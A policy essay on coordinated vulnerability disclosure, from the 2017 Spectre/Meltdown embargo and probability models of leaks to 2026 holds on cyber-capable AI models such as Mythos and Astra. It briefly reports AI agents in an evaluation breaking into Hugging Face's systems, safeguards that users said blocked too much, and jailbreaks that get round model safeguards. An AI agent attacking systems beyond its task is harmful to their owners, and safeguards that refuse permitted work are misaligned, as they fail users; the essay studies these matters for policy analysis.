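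Companies often want a non-disclosure agreement before they share details of a flaw, as Intel did with its customers. The Linux kernel team cannot sign one because it is not a legal body. It instead offers a memorandum of understanding, in which developers promise to keep the secret. A developer who breaks the promise loses access to that case and to later ones. The Linux Foundation runs the servers, so its technical staff could in principle read the messages, but their employment contracts require them to keep the contents confidential.

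The procedure also calls for the reporting company to list everyone else it has told or intends to tell, so that developers at different firms can talk to one another. Nobody seems to have had such a list in 2017.

Under this procedure, only people who can help repair a flaw learn of it early. Users and vendors who just need time to prepare are not entitled to early notice. Cook, in *Documentation*, proposed making this explicit in October 2023 because of "a repeated misunderstanding" about the purpose of the list. His patch stated that the team coordinates only fixes, gives no advance notification and expects "total radio silence" during an embargo. A small cloud company that learned of Meltdown from the news would therefore learn of the next such flaw from the news too. Linux developers sided with Intel on this question and against Manion, who wanted vendors to warn more defenders.

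The procedure covers hardware only. Dirty Frag was a software flaw, and its fixes went through public review.

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association whose members include corporate and government security teams, updated its guidelines for multi-party disclosure in 2020. The guidelines cover all kinds of products. They advise vendors to identify in advance the suppliers and customers they depend on, set up secure ways to reach them, bring in a coordinator when a case is too large to handle themselves, and prepare for early disclosure. Chip makers that had followed this advice in 2017 would probably not have assumed that Google's responders already knew about the vulnerabilities.

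But the guidelines are voluntary. They encourage vendors to think about who will need a fix and let them decide whom to tell. They do not require a report to CERT/CC or any government, so a company could follow them and still leave out everyone Congress thought the chip makers should have warned.

### Duties to tell governments

Two laws go further and take part of the decision away from the companies.

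Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also inform affected users. The duty covers products already on the market, including older processors.

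Even under this law, the companies would not have had to tell European authorities about Spectre and Meltdown during the embargo, because the duty begins with evidence of an attack and Intel said it had seen none. The law therefore gives governments the least warning about flaws that attackers can use without leaving a trace, though governments have as much reason to want warning of those. If one of the companies had discovered an attack in October 2017, it could have kept quiet until January, whereas this law would require it to report the attack within a day.

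Such a report would also let more people know about the vulnerability when secrecy matters most. The team that receives it normally passes it on to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is sold. The act allows the team to delay this on security grounds, including when coordinated disclosure is under way. How well that works will depend on how often teams grant a delay, and after less than a month there is no record of that yet.

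China's rule is stricter. Since 1 September 2021, a company that provides network products (hardware or software) in China has had to report any vulnerability in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The rule also forbids people to give undisclosed details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

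The ministry has shown that it expects early notice of vulnerabilities. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and the company followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure by reporting it to the software's American maintainers. Chinese media said that the ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly informed the ministry as well.

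The rule strengthens the senators' concern about giving Huawei early notice. If a chip maker warned Huawei or Lenovo today of a flaw in the processors inside their computers, that company would apparently have two days to inform the ministry. The chip maker would have to assume the Chinese government knew. It could leave Chinese manufacturers out, but then their customers, many of them outside China, would only start fixing their computers on the day the flaw was published. It could also warn its own government when it warned the Chinese manufacturers.

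Researchers who tell a Chinese vendor about a flaw can also start the two-day period for reporting it to the Chinese ministry. The European researchers who found the RISC-V flaws of August 2026 very probably did this when they told T-Head, an Alibaba company whose help they needed with a mitigation. A company that sells in both China and Europe may now have to report a flaw to the Chinese ministry before anyone has exploited it, but it doesn't have to tell European authorities until an attack begins.

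## What formal models say about how long a shared secret lasts

CERT/CC and Manion both warned that a secret becomes harder to keep as more parties hold it for longer. The later embargoes did little to support this, but simple probability shows how the warning could still be right. It cannot show what happened in 2017, because nobody has measured how often organisations leak the secrets they are told, so the leak rates below are illustrative.

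### The arithmetic of leaks

Suppose N organisations know a secret, and each has the same probability, q, of leaking it in any given month. Each keeps the secret for a month with probability 1 − q. If the organisations leak independently of one another, the secret survives for t months with probability (1 − q)^(Nt).

If q is 1% and t is seven months, roughly the length of the 2017 embargo, a secret shared among seven organisations survives with a probability of about 0.61. Seven is the number of organisations the House committee questioned. With 50 organisations, slightly more than the 46 vendors on CERT/CC's public list, the probability falls to about 0.03. For a given q, the probability depends only on the product of N and t, so doubling the number of organisations lowers it as much as doubling the time. This supports Manion's advice to keep broad embargoes short.

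Organisations can be told the secret at different times. If seven hold it for seven months and another 43 join for the last month, the exponent falls from 350 to 92, and the probability that the secret lasts is about 0.40. Telling most organisations late therefore keeps much of the secrecy of a small group, but it gives them only a month to test their updates.

The same calculation estimates how much Intel reduced the risk of a leak by not telling US-CERT. Telling one more organisation for the whole seven months would have cut the survival probability by about 7% in relative terms, for example from 0.61 to 0.57. Telling it for only the last month would have cut it by 1%. These figures may be too high for US-CERT, given the clean record Manion described. For 50 organisations to have an even chance of keeping a secret for seven months, each could leak only about once in 42 years. That may be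 less demanding than it sounds, because such leaks were rare in Manion's experience.

The independence assumption is doubtful. In 2017 several companies relied on the same public Linux patches, and those patches gave outsiders their best clues. Another company that waited quietly for the patches would have added little to the risk of discovery. That risk also changed over time, because outsiders had almost nothing to notice before 31 October.

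Flaws also differ in how likely they are to leak. Suppose that half of all embargoes cover flaws so obscure that nobody ever leaks them, and that in the other half each organisation leaks with a probability of 2% a month. The average is still 1%, but the chance that 50 organisations keep a secret for seven months rises from 0.03 to 0.50. The number of organisations would still matter enormously for the flaws that can leak, but someone who looked only at the results would see many large embargoes succeed and might conclude that it hardly matters. A dozen cases that differ in many other ways are too few to reveal this effect.

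### Rediscovery

Even if no insider leaks the secret, someone outside the group can discover the flaw. Suppose outsiders find and publish it with probability r in any month, regardless of the number of insiders. The secret then survives t months with probability (1 − q)^(Nt) × (1 − r)^t. If r is 3%, the probability that seven organisations keep the secret for seven months falls from 0.61 to 0.49.

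| Who holds the secret | Survives seven months, leaks only (q = 1%) | Survives seven months, leaks and rediscovery (r = 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 organisations throughout | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 7 throughout, 43 more for the last month | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 50 organisations throughout | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Any number that never leak | 1.00 | 0.81 |

No amount of discretion can raise the chance above 0.81 in this example. Only a shorter embargo can.

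Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure rediscovery. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the American research organisation RAND, examined a private stockpile of exploits and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year. *Vulnerability Rediscovery*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris at Harvard, used records from Google, Mozilla and others and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws had a second independent finder within a year. These figures equal roughly 0.5% a month for RAND and 1.3% to 1.8% for Harvard. The Harvard rate is higher partly because it includes duplicate reports that finders made privately to vendors.

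Both studies dealt mainly with software, and an average can mislead when many researchers are already exploring the area where a flaw lies, as they were with speculative execution in 2017. Jericho gives an older example, a Windows flaw from 2009 that at least six parties found independently.

The studies also predate AI tools that can search code for flaws. According to Open Source Security's *Vulnerability economics* (2026), language models let nearly anyone find vulnerabilities, although people dispute the quality of the results. Jericho expects more rediscovery because these tools do most of the searching, so two people who run the same tool on the same code will tend to find the same flaws.

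Jericho cites an experiment by AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools. Anthropic had announced several flaws found by Mythos, a restricted-access model. AISLE gave the relevant code to small, cheap models that anyone can download. All eight, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, detected the main flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. Another small model worked out the core of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

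The experiment replicated only part of what Mythos had done, because AISLE had isolated the faulty code beforehand, and finding the right few lines in a large program is much of the work. Since the models were tested on code known to be faulty, the experiment also could not measure how often they raise false alarms about sound code. And AISLE has a commercial interest in concluding that cheap models are good enough. Jericho acknowledges the shortcut but thinks anyone willing to spend time and money could manage without it.

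AISLE's result is better evidence that cheap models can recognise a flaw once they are pointed to it. That ability threatens embargoes in particular, because early patches show where the flaw is. The first Dirty Frag fix did this for an outsider, who said he had used no AI.

Neither AISLE nor Jericho measured a monthly rate, so it is unclear how far r has risen since 2017. If r reached 10%, a secret would have a 73% chance of lasting three months and a 48% chance of lasting seven, even if nobody in the group leaked it. The rise may be smaller for processors, because AI tools can read Linux's code but not Intel's unpublished designs.

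### The unilateralist's curse

A member may also end an embargo deliberately, because it believes publication would do more good than harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) modelled such decisions in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each of N actors can take an action alone, such as publishing a secret. The action's true value, V, is negative, so nobody should take it. But each actor sees only an estimate, V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero.

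If each of N actors independently makes this mistake with probability p, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one acts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 10%, the probability that at least one acts is 41% for five actors and 88% for 20.

The formula resembles the one for leaks, but here nobody is careless or selfish. Even if the average estimate is exactly right, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of many is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, since the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

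How much this matters depends on how harmful the action is compared with the spread of opinion about it. If the errors follow a bell curve and V is one standard deviation below zero, there is about an even chance that at least one of four actors will act. If V is three standard deviations below zero, the chance is just under 1% for seven actors and about 7% for 50.

This may explain why no member of the 2017 embargo seems to have published deliberately before January. During the autumn, members were unlikely to misjudge publication as a good idea, because their own customers lacked defences. By 3 January outsiders could demonstrate Meltdown, so publishing was much easier to justify.

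N also has to include people outside the agreement who could work out the secret. Bostrom and colleagues use the hydrogen bomb as an example. Probably only four governments knew how it worked in the late 1970s, and each had chosen to stay silent. Staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, then pieced together the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

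Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy they call the principle of conformity, under which people acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. One way is to share information and reasoning until the disagreement disappears. Another is for each actor to demand a higher estimate before acting, much as a prudent bidder lowers a bid. In an example where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. A third is for actors to keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a vote, an existing institution or even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide.

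An embargo's common date leaves the decision to the group in this way. Members wait for the date instead of each repeatedly judging whether publication would do good. Project Zero set the date of the 2017 embargo after consulting others, which was closer to letting one designated party decide than to holding a vote. Such a rule stops the most optimistic member from deciding for everyone, but the outcome then depends on how well one party judges. Biologists made a more collective decision in mid-1974, when a large group agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA. Their moratorium held until a conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975, so it lasted about as long as the 2017 embargo.

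Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should have a vote. The parties able to act are the easiest to identify, but others may suffer the consequences. An actor who intends to ignore the result has a weak claim to take part. In 2017, the hospitals and small cloud companies outside the embargo had no say over the disclosure date, though they bore some of the risk.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a historical objection to the principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their peers, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to others with access to them. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies suppressed dissent so heavily that the curse may have corrected an opposite bias. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply,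 builds on the objection.

Another reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, disputes the common belief that the curse affects agents of every kind. Bostrom and colleagues largely agree with this reply, because an actor who understands the problem can raise its own threshold without consulting anyone. But they doubt that people can calculate how far to raise it in practice. A fixed embargo date makes that calculation unnecessary.

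The historical objection is partly persuasive for embargoes. A member that had quietly warned hospitals in December 2017 would have broken the agreement, but Manion's testimony suggests the warning might have done good.

### Separating skill from luck

When an embargo holds, its members may just have been lucky. In *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky*, Householder and Spring (2022) proposed a way to distinguish skill from luck across many cases, and CERT/CC has since included this method in its guidance.

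CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* reduces each case to the order of six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, users install it, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and attacks begin. Six events can occur in 720 orders, but only 70 meet the model's constraints. A vendor cannot fix a flaw it does not know about, and users cannot install a fix that does not exist. The model also assumes that vendors know at least as much as the public, and that a public exploit reveals the flaw.

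CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* lists 12 preferences about the order of events in a vulnerability's history. For instance, it treats it as very desirable that users install a fix before attacks begin. The best history satisfies all 12 preferences.

CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* calculates how often the events in a disclosure would fall in a particular order by luck, assuming that each possible next event is equally likely at every stage. Under that assumption, a fix would be ready before the public learned of the flaw in 11% of cases, and users would have installed it by then in fewer than 4%. The vendor would learn of the flaw before attacks began in 75% of cases.

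CERT/CC's *Discriminating Skill and Luck in Observations* then defines a skill coefficient:

skill = (observed frequency − frequency by luck) / (1 − frequency by luck)

A score of 1 means the vendor always succeeds, and 0 means it does no better than luck. A vendor that learns of 70% of its flaws before attacks begin scores below zero, because luck alone would give 75%.

CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* applies the measure to Microsoft's updates from March 2017 to May 2020. Of 2,694 vulnerabilities, 2,610 had a fix ready before the public knew of them, which CERT/CC converts into a skill score of about 0.97. Because Microsoft usually announces a flaw by releasing the fix, a high score mostly shows that flaws seldom became public before Microsoft announced them. CERT/CC also acknowledges that "skill" here covers every departure from what luck would produce, including those caused by a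 shortage of attackers.

The 2017 embargo does not fit into one history, because vendors were at different stages on the publication date. The table places three of them in CERT/CC's ranking, which runs from 1 for the worst order of events to 62 for the best. It treats Azure as fully updated, counts a fix as ready only when users could get it, and assumes that an exploit became public before 9 January. It puts attacks last because Intel had seen none.

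| Vendor | Order of events | Rank | Preferences met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, for Azure | Vendor learns, fix ready, fix installed, public learns, exploit public, attacks | 62 | 12 of 12 |
| Canonical, for Ubuntu | Vendor learns, public learns, exploit public, fix ready, fix installed, attacks | 37 | 8 of 12 |
| An operating-system project outside the embargo | Public learns, vendor learns, exploit public, fix ready, fix installed, attacks | 28 | 7 of 12 |

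Although Canonical knew of the flaws in advance, by this measure it ended up closer to a project with no advance notice than to Azure. But the ranking doesn't account for time. Canonical's patches came only six days after publication, while a project with no advance notice might have needed weeks.

One case is not enough to distinguish skill from luck for any of these vendors. An estimate for large hardware embargoes would need a complete list of them, including those that ended without any public history.

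### The 2017 embargo as a series of states

CERT/CC has also designed Vultron, a protocol for coordinating multi-party disclosure. An embargo is always in one of five states: none, proposed, active, under revision or exited. Participants change the state by proposing a date, accepting or rejecting it, or ending the embargo. The old date stays in force while they discuss a new one, so a dispute over an extension never leaves the embargo without an agreed end date.

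Vultron came after Spectre and Meltdown, but the 2017 embargo fits it well. In June, Project Zero proposed a 90-day embargo, and the chip makers in effect accepted. If AMD's account is right, the parties then proposed and accepted an extension to 3 January and another to 9 January, and ended the embargo early. The flaws became public on 3 January, the same day they would have if the parties had rejected the second extension.

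If participants disagree about how long the embargo should initially last, CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* recommends that they accept the shortest period anyone proposes and then discuss longer ones as revisions. This gives the most impatient member considerable power, as in the unilateralist's curse. But that member could publish alone anyway, and CERT/CC considers a short embargo usually better than none. The chip makers did much the same in 2017, when they started from Project Zero's 90 days and asked for more.

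Vultron also has rules for ending an embargo early. Participants must end it immediately when information about the vulnerability becomes public. They should end it if they have evidence that adversaries are exploiting the vulnerability or have an exploit, and they may end it if adversaries know the technical details. They may also end it once enough vendors are ready, even if others are not, after considering market share, the supply chain and the danger to critical infrastructure.

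These rules would not have fully settled the argument over Google's conduct. Each case has one embargo for everyone involved, so the proof of Meltdown on 3 January also ended the embargo on Spectre if the two flaws formed a single case. The embargo on Spectre could have continued if they were separate cases, but the companies had tied both flaws to one date, which favours treating them as a single case. Even so, CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* describes the purpose of an embargo as a period of silence, not an exact schedule for publication. The end of the embargo would have allowed Google to publish the details of Spectre but not required it to.

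### The chip makers' dilemma

The models so far have left out commercial rivalry. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2020) argue in *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* that rivalry traps chip makers in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating.

Chip makers face a dilemma in repairing Spectre because a thorough defence would slow a processor down, and buyers can compare speed much more easily than security. In an example with invented numbers, two chip makers each earn 3 if both build the defence and 2 if neither does. If only one builds it, that firm earns 1 and its faster rival earns 4. Each firm earns more by leaving the defence out, whatever its rival does, so both leave it out and earn 2 instead of 3. Hastings and Sethumadhavan conclude that Spectre will remain unresolved unless someone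 outside the market applies pressure.

In their view, Meltdown avoided the dilemma because it affected Intel but not AMD, its main rival in desktop and server processors. Buyers learned of the difference through heavy publicity, so Intel had a commercial reason to repair its chips, and it announced processors with built-in fixes in late 2018.

The 2017 embargo, in which Intel, AMD and Arm cooperated for seven months, is consistent with this argument because keeping the secret was a different game from repairing the flaw. A chip maker that revealed Spectre early would have exposed its own customers and gained no advantage in speed. Hastings and Sethumadhavan also say that vendors have strong incentives to delay disclosure. Each chip maker could therefore prefer silence whatever its rivals did, so it needed little trust in them to keep quiet itself.

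AMD had more to gain from speaking, because it could have advertised that Meltdown did not affect its chips. But Spectre did affect them, and AMD would need its rivals' cooperation again. Firms that expect to meet repeatedly can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma. With the numbers above, a firm that cheats earns 4 once and then 2 in every later round if its rival stops cooperating. It would do at least as well to keep earning 3, provided each round is worth at least half as much to it as the one before. CERT/CC leaves vendors free to choose their future partners, so a firm that broke an embargo might hear late about the next flaw. Researchers reported the next one, Foreshadow, to Intel on 3 January 2018, the day Meltdown became public.

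The evidence on repair is harder to interpret. Chip makers issued microcode that slowed some of their products, which one would not expect from the simple dilemma. But researchers have kept finding related flaws, which is consistent with it. Hastings and Sethumadhavan say that nobody has found a widely accepted technical solution to Spectre, so the continuing flaws could be due to the difficulty of the problem as much as to a lack of cooperation.

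Competitors have shared such a cost in another part of the industry. The makers of memory chips and the makers of memory controllers could have blamed each other for Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts memory. Both groups belong to JEDEC, a trade body whose standards memory makers must follow to sell widely. JEDEC's first defence, in 2014, was optional and often failed. In 2020 it adopted a stricter one that divides the work between the two groups, though researchers had not yet tested it when Hastings and Sethumadhavan wrote their paper.

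JEDEC also includes large buyers of memory, who lose more from insecure chips than the makers do and probably pushed it to act, according to Hastings and Sethumadhavan. Processor makers had no equivalent body. Hastings and Sethumadhavan propose one that would mediate disclosure, so that researchers would no longer have to wait on a vendor's terms, and could press vendors to repair their products. Members of the 2017 embargo managed without such a body, but they were asked only to stay silent while they prepared mitigations, not to give up speed or sales for a lasting repair.

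## What AI developers have done when a capability looked dangerous

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model because it was unusually good at breaking into computers. Each decided alone, and neither mentions an agreement with a rival in its account of the decision. Both companies were selling the models they described as dangerous, so their accounts need checking against those of government testers, who measured how soon other developers caught up.

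### Anthropic's hold on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on 24 February 2026. In tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, gives these skills as the main reason. According to a footnote, the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing dangerous models. No rule had required the hold, so Anthropic could decide when to end it.

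Anthropic instead gave access, for cybersecurity work only, to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations received access. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft had all taken part in the 2017 embargo. The aim was similar, since the partners could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. But Anthropic announced what the model could do, rather than keeping it secret, and restricted who could use it.

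Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic in AI, took part as users of Mythos Preview and also offered it through their cloud services. The announcement includes no promise from either company to hold back a similar model of its own. OpenAI was not among the launch partners.

Anthropic still earned some revenue from the model during the hold. After committing up to $100 million in free use, it charged partners $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens the model produced. Anthropic gave up the general market for a while but kept some large customers, so the hold cost it less than complete silence would have.

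Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing documents and one unnamed person, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly for the two weeks since. Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group was a third-party contractor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the group had guessed the model's web address. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), the group did not use the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its vendors' systems and had found no sign of any effect on its core systems.

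If these reports are right, the leak came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, and none of the partners was to blame. It was also easier to repair than a leaked vulnerability, because Anthropic could shut the users out, while the details of a flaw like Meltdown can't be withdrawn once people have read them. A developer has this advantage only while it keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) on computers it controls.

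### How Anthropic loosened its hold

By June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious or critical flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would join once they met the company's security requirements. Many worked in fields the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Congress thought the chip makers should have warned organisations like these in 2017. This time, such organisations waited eight weeks longer than the large technology companies to be included.

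Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing the many vulnerabilities the model could find. A 2017-style embargo gives vendors time to fix a few known flaws, but Glasswing's partners had thousands, and the model would find more as it examined more code. The hold therefore couldn't end when a fixed set of patches was complete.

Anthropic also wrote on 2 June that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public after a 63-day wait. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described this as the first Mythos-class model for general use. Anthropic said that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same new model in two forms. Fable 5 blocked risky work in cybersecurity and biology, while a small group of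 trusted partners received Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted.

The two June statements are hard to reconcile, though Anthropic may have meant that it lacked safeguards that were both strong and precise. It had been testing Fable's safeguards for weeks, and many users later complained that the safeguards blocked too much. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to release the model, since it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Its published reasons do not show how much this affected the release date.

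The US government then ordered Anthropic, on 12 June, to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. It believed that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, known flaws, and it said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

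Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, and the order did not give the government's evidence. But the order applied only to Anthropic. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, anyone who wanted this capability could still get it from a rival. In that case, the suspension lost Anthropic business without removing the danger. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

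The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Anthropic had earlier chosen its partners itself, but by November 2026, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, cybersecurity teams and life scientists could apply to buy a newer version through verification programmes. Prices started at $8 for input and $40 for output, about a third of what Mythos Preview had cost.

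By then the restrictions depended more on safeguards than on keeping a particular model from the public. Anthropic's general-purpose Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test when the company turned its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use, scored 61.7%. The public therefore had a model at least as skilled in this area as a restricted one, with safeguards that were supposed to block the use of that skill. Anyone who knew a jailbreak that defeated the safeguards could get around the restriction.

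### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI followed a written policy, its Preparedness Framework. The framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, without a person guiding the work, the model can either find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

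In early August 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that answers to the public test had influenced the result, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. During that test, Astra found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

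The hold also covered some of Astra's development. In July, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its controls, and kept one large training run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, about four weeks after announcing the delay. The general version refuses advanced cyber work. A small group of testers received the full capability first, and OpenAI planned to give it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Fortune (2026), the testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, but OpenAI would not name them. Anthropic had published the names of its launch partners, so outsiders could see which industries it had left out.

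OpenAI itself judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release under its framework. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate monitoring systems might have caught some of the requests that Astra didn't refuse.

Competitors did not wait for OpenAI. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day OpenAI published its assessment of Astra, according to the technology site 9to5Mac. OpenAI also kept selling cyber tools during the delay. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, days after postponing Astra. Fortune described sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue for the company.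 OpenAI committed $1 billion over six months to subsidise access for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers.

The two companies adopted much the same policy, with no sign that they had agreed on it. Both sold the general model with its riskiest skills blocked and offered those skills to vetted defenders. The policy was easier to adopt because both could keep selling, so their conduct is weak evidence of what either would do if holding back meant giving up a whole product while a rival sold a similar one.

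### How soon others caught up

Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was short. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. With so few attempts, two equally good models would produce a gap that large in Mythos Preview's favour nearly one time in five. Mythos Preview was probably still stronger, because it also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before. But GPT-5.5 had come fairly close while Mythos Preview was still restricted, and by 12 June GPT-5.5 was available to the public, with safeguards.

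Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, are a bigger problem for a hold. Their developers cannot monitor private copies or take them back, and users can remove the safeguards. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading Chinese open-weight models with closed models, which people can use only through services the developer controls. It estimated that the open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025.

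| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Gap between release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 70 short cyber tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | The Last Ones | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 months |

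The estimate depends on the test. UK AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks, and a model with the necessary hacking skill may still fail on one through poor planning. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The simulated network has no defenders, which makes it easier to attack than a well-run company.

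UK AISI warned against applying its results, which covered only cyber capabilities, to other capabilities. A developer holding back a model that could help to make a biological weapon, for example, could not assume that it had the same 4 to 7 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared models across more areas, including software, science and mathematics. It found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. That gap is within the same range, but the gap in a particular dangerous capability can be much smaller or larger than the average.

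If the cyber lag had also applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between August and November 2026. UK AISI cautioned against this kind of projection because it could not tell whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Early evidence was mixed from Kimi K3, a Chinese model released on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced its hold. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model completed The Last Ones in one of 10 attempts. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It also did not take full control of the target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in about 20.

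Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights by the end of July. Open-weight models may also be cheap to run. UK AISI put the cost of one long attempt on a simulated network at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker using a weaker but cheaper model can make many more attempts for the same money.

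A hold that included every closed developer might therefore have given defenders about as much time as the 2017 embargo did, but the developers could not have chosen when it ended. Any capable company outside the agreement could have ended it by publishing its model's weights, an example of the unilateralist's curse. AISLE's experiment with small models suggests that part of the capability, recognising a flaw in code already known to be faulty, was available outside Anthropic even at the start.

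### Steps towards joint decisions

AI developers have found it easier to agree on sharing information than on withholding products. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in AI systems, threats from people who misuse them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. A member can therefore warn rivals about what its model can do, but the rivals do not have to hold anything back in response.

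OpenAI was also working with other companies in 2026 on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. This could help with disputes like the one over Fable 5, in which Anthropic considered a finding minor but the government had apparently suspended two models because of it. A shared scale would let developers and governments discuss the same measurement, though it would not settle how severe a jailbreak must be before a developer withdraws its model.

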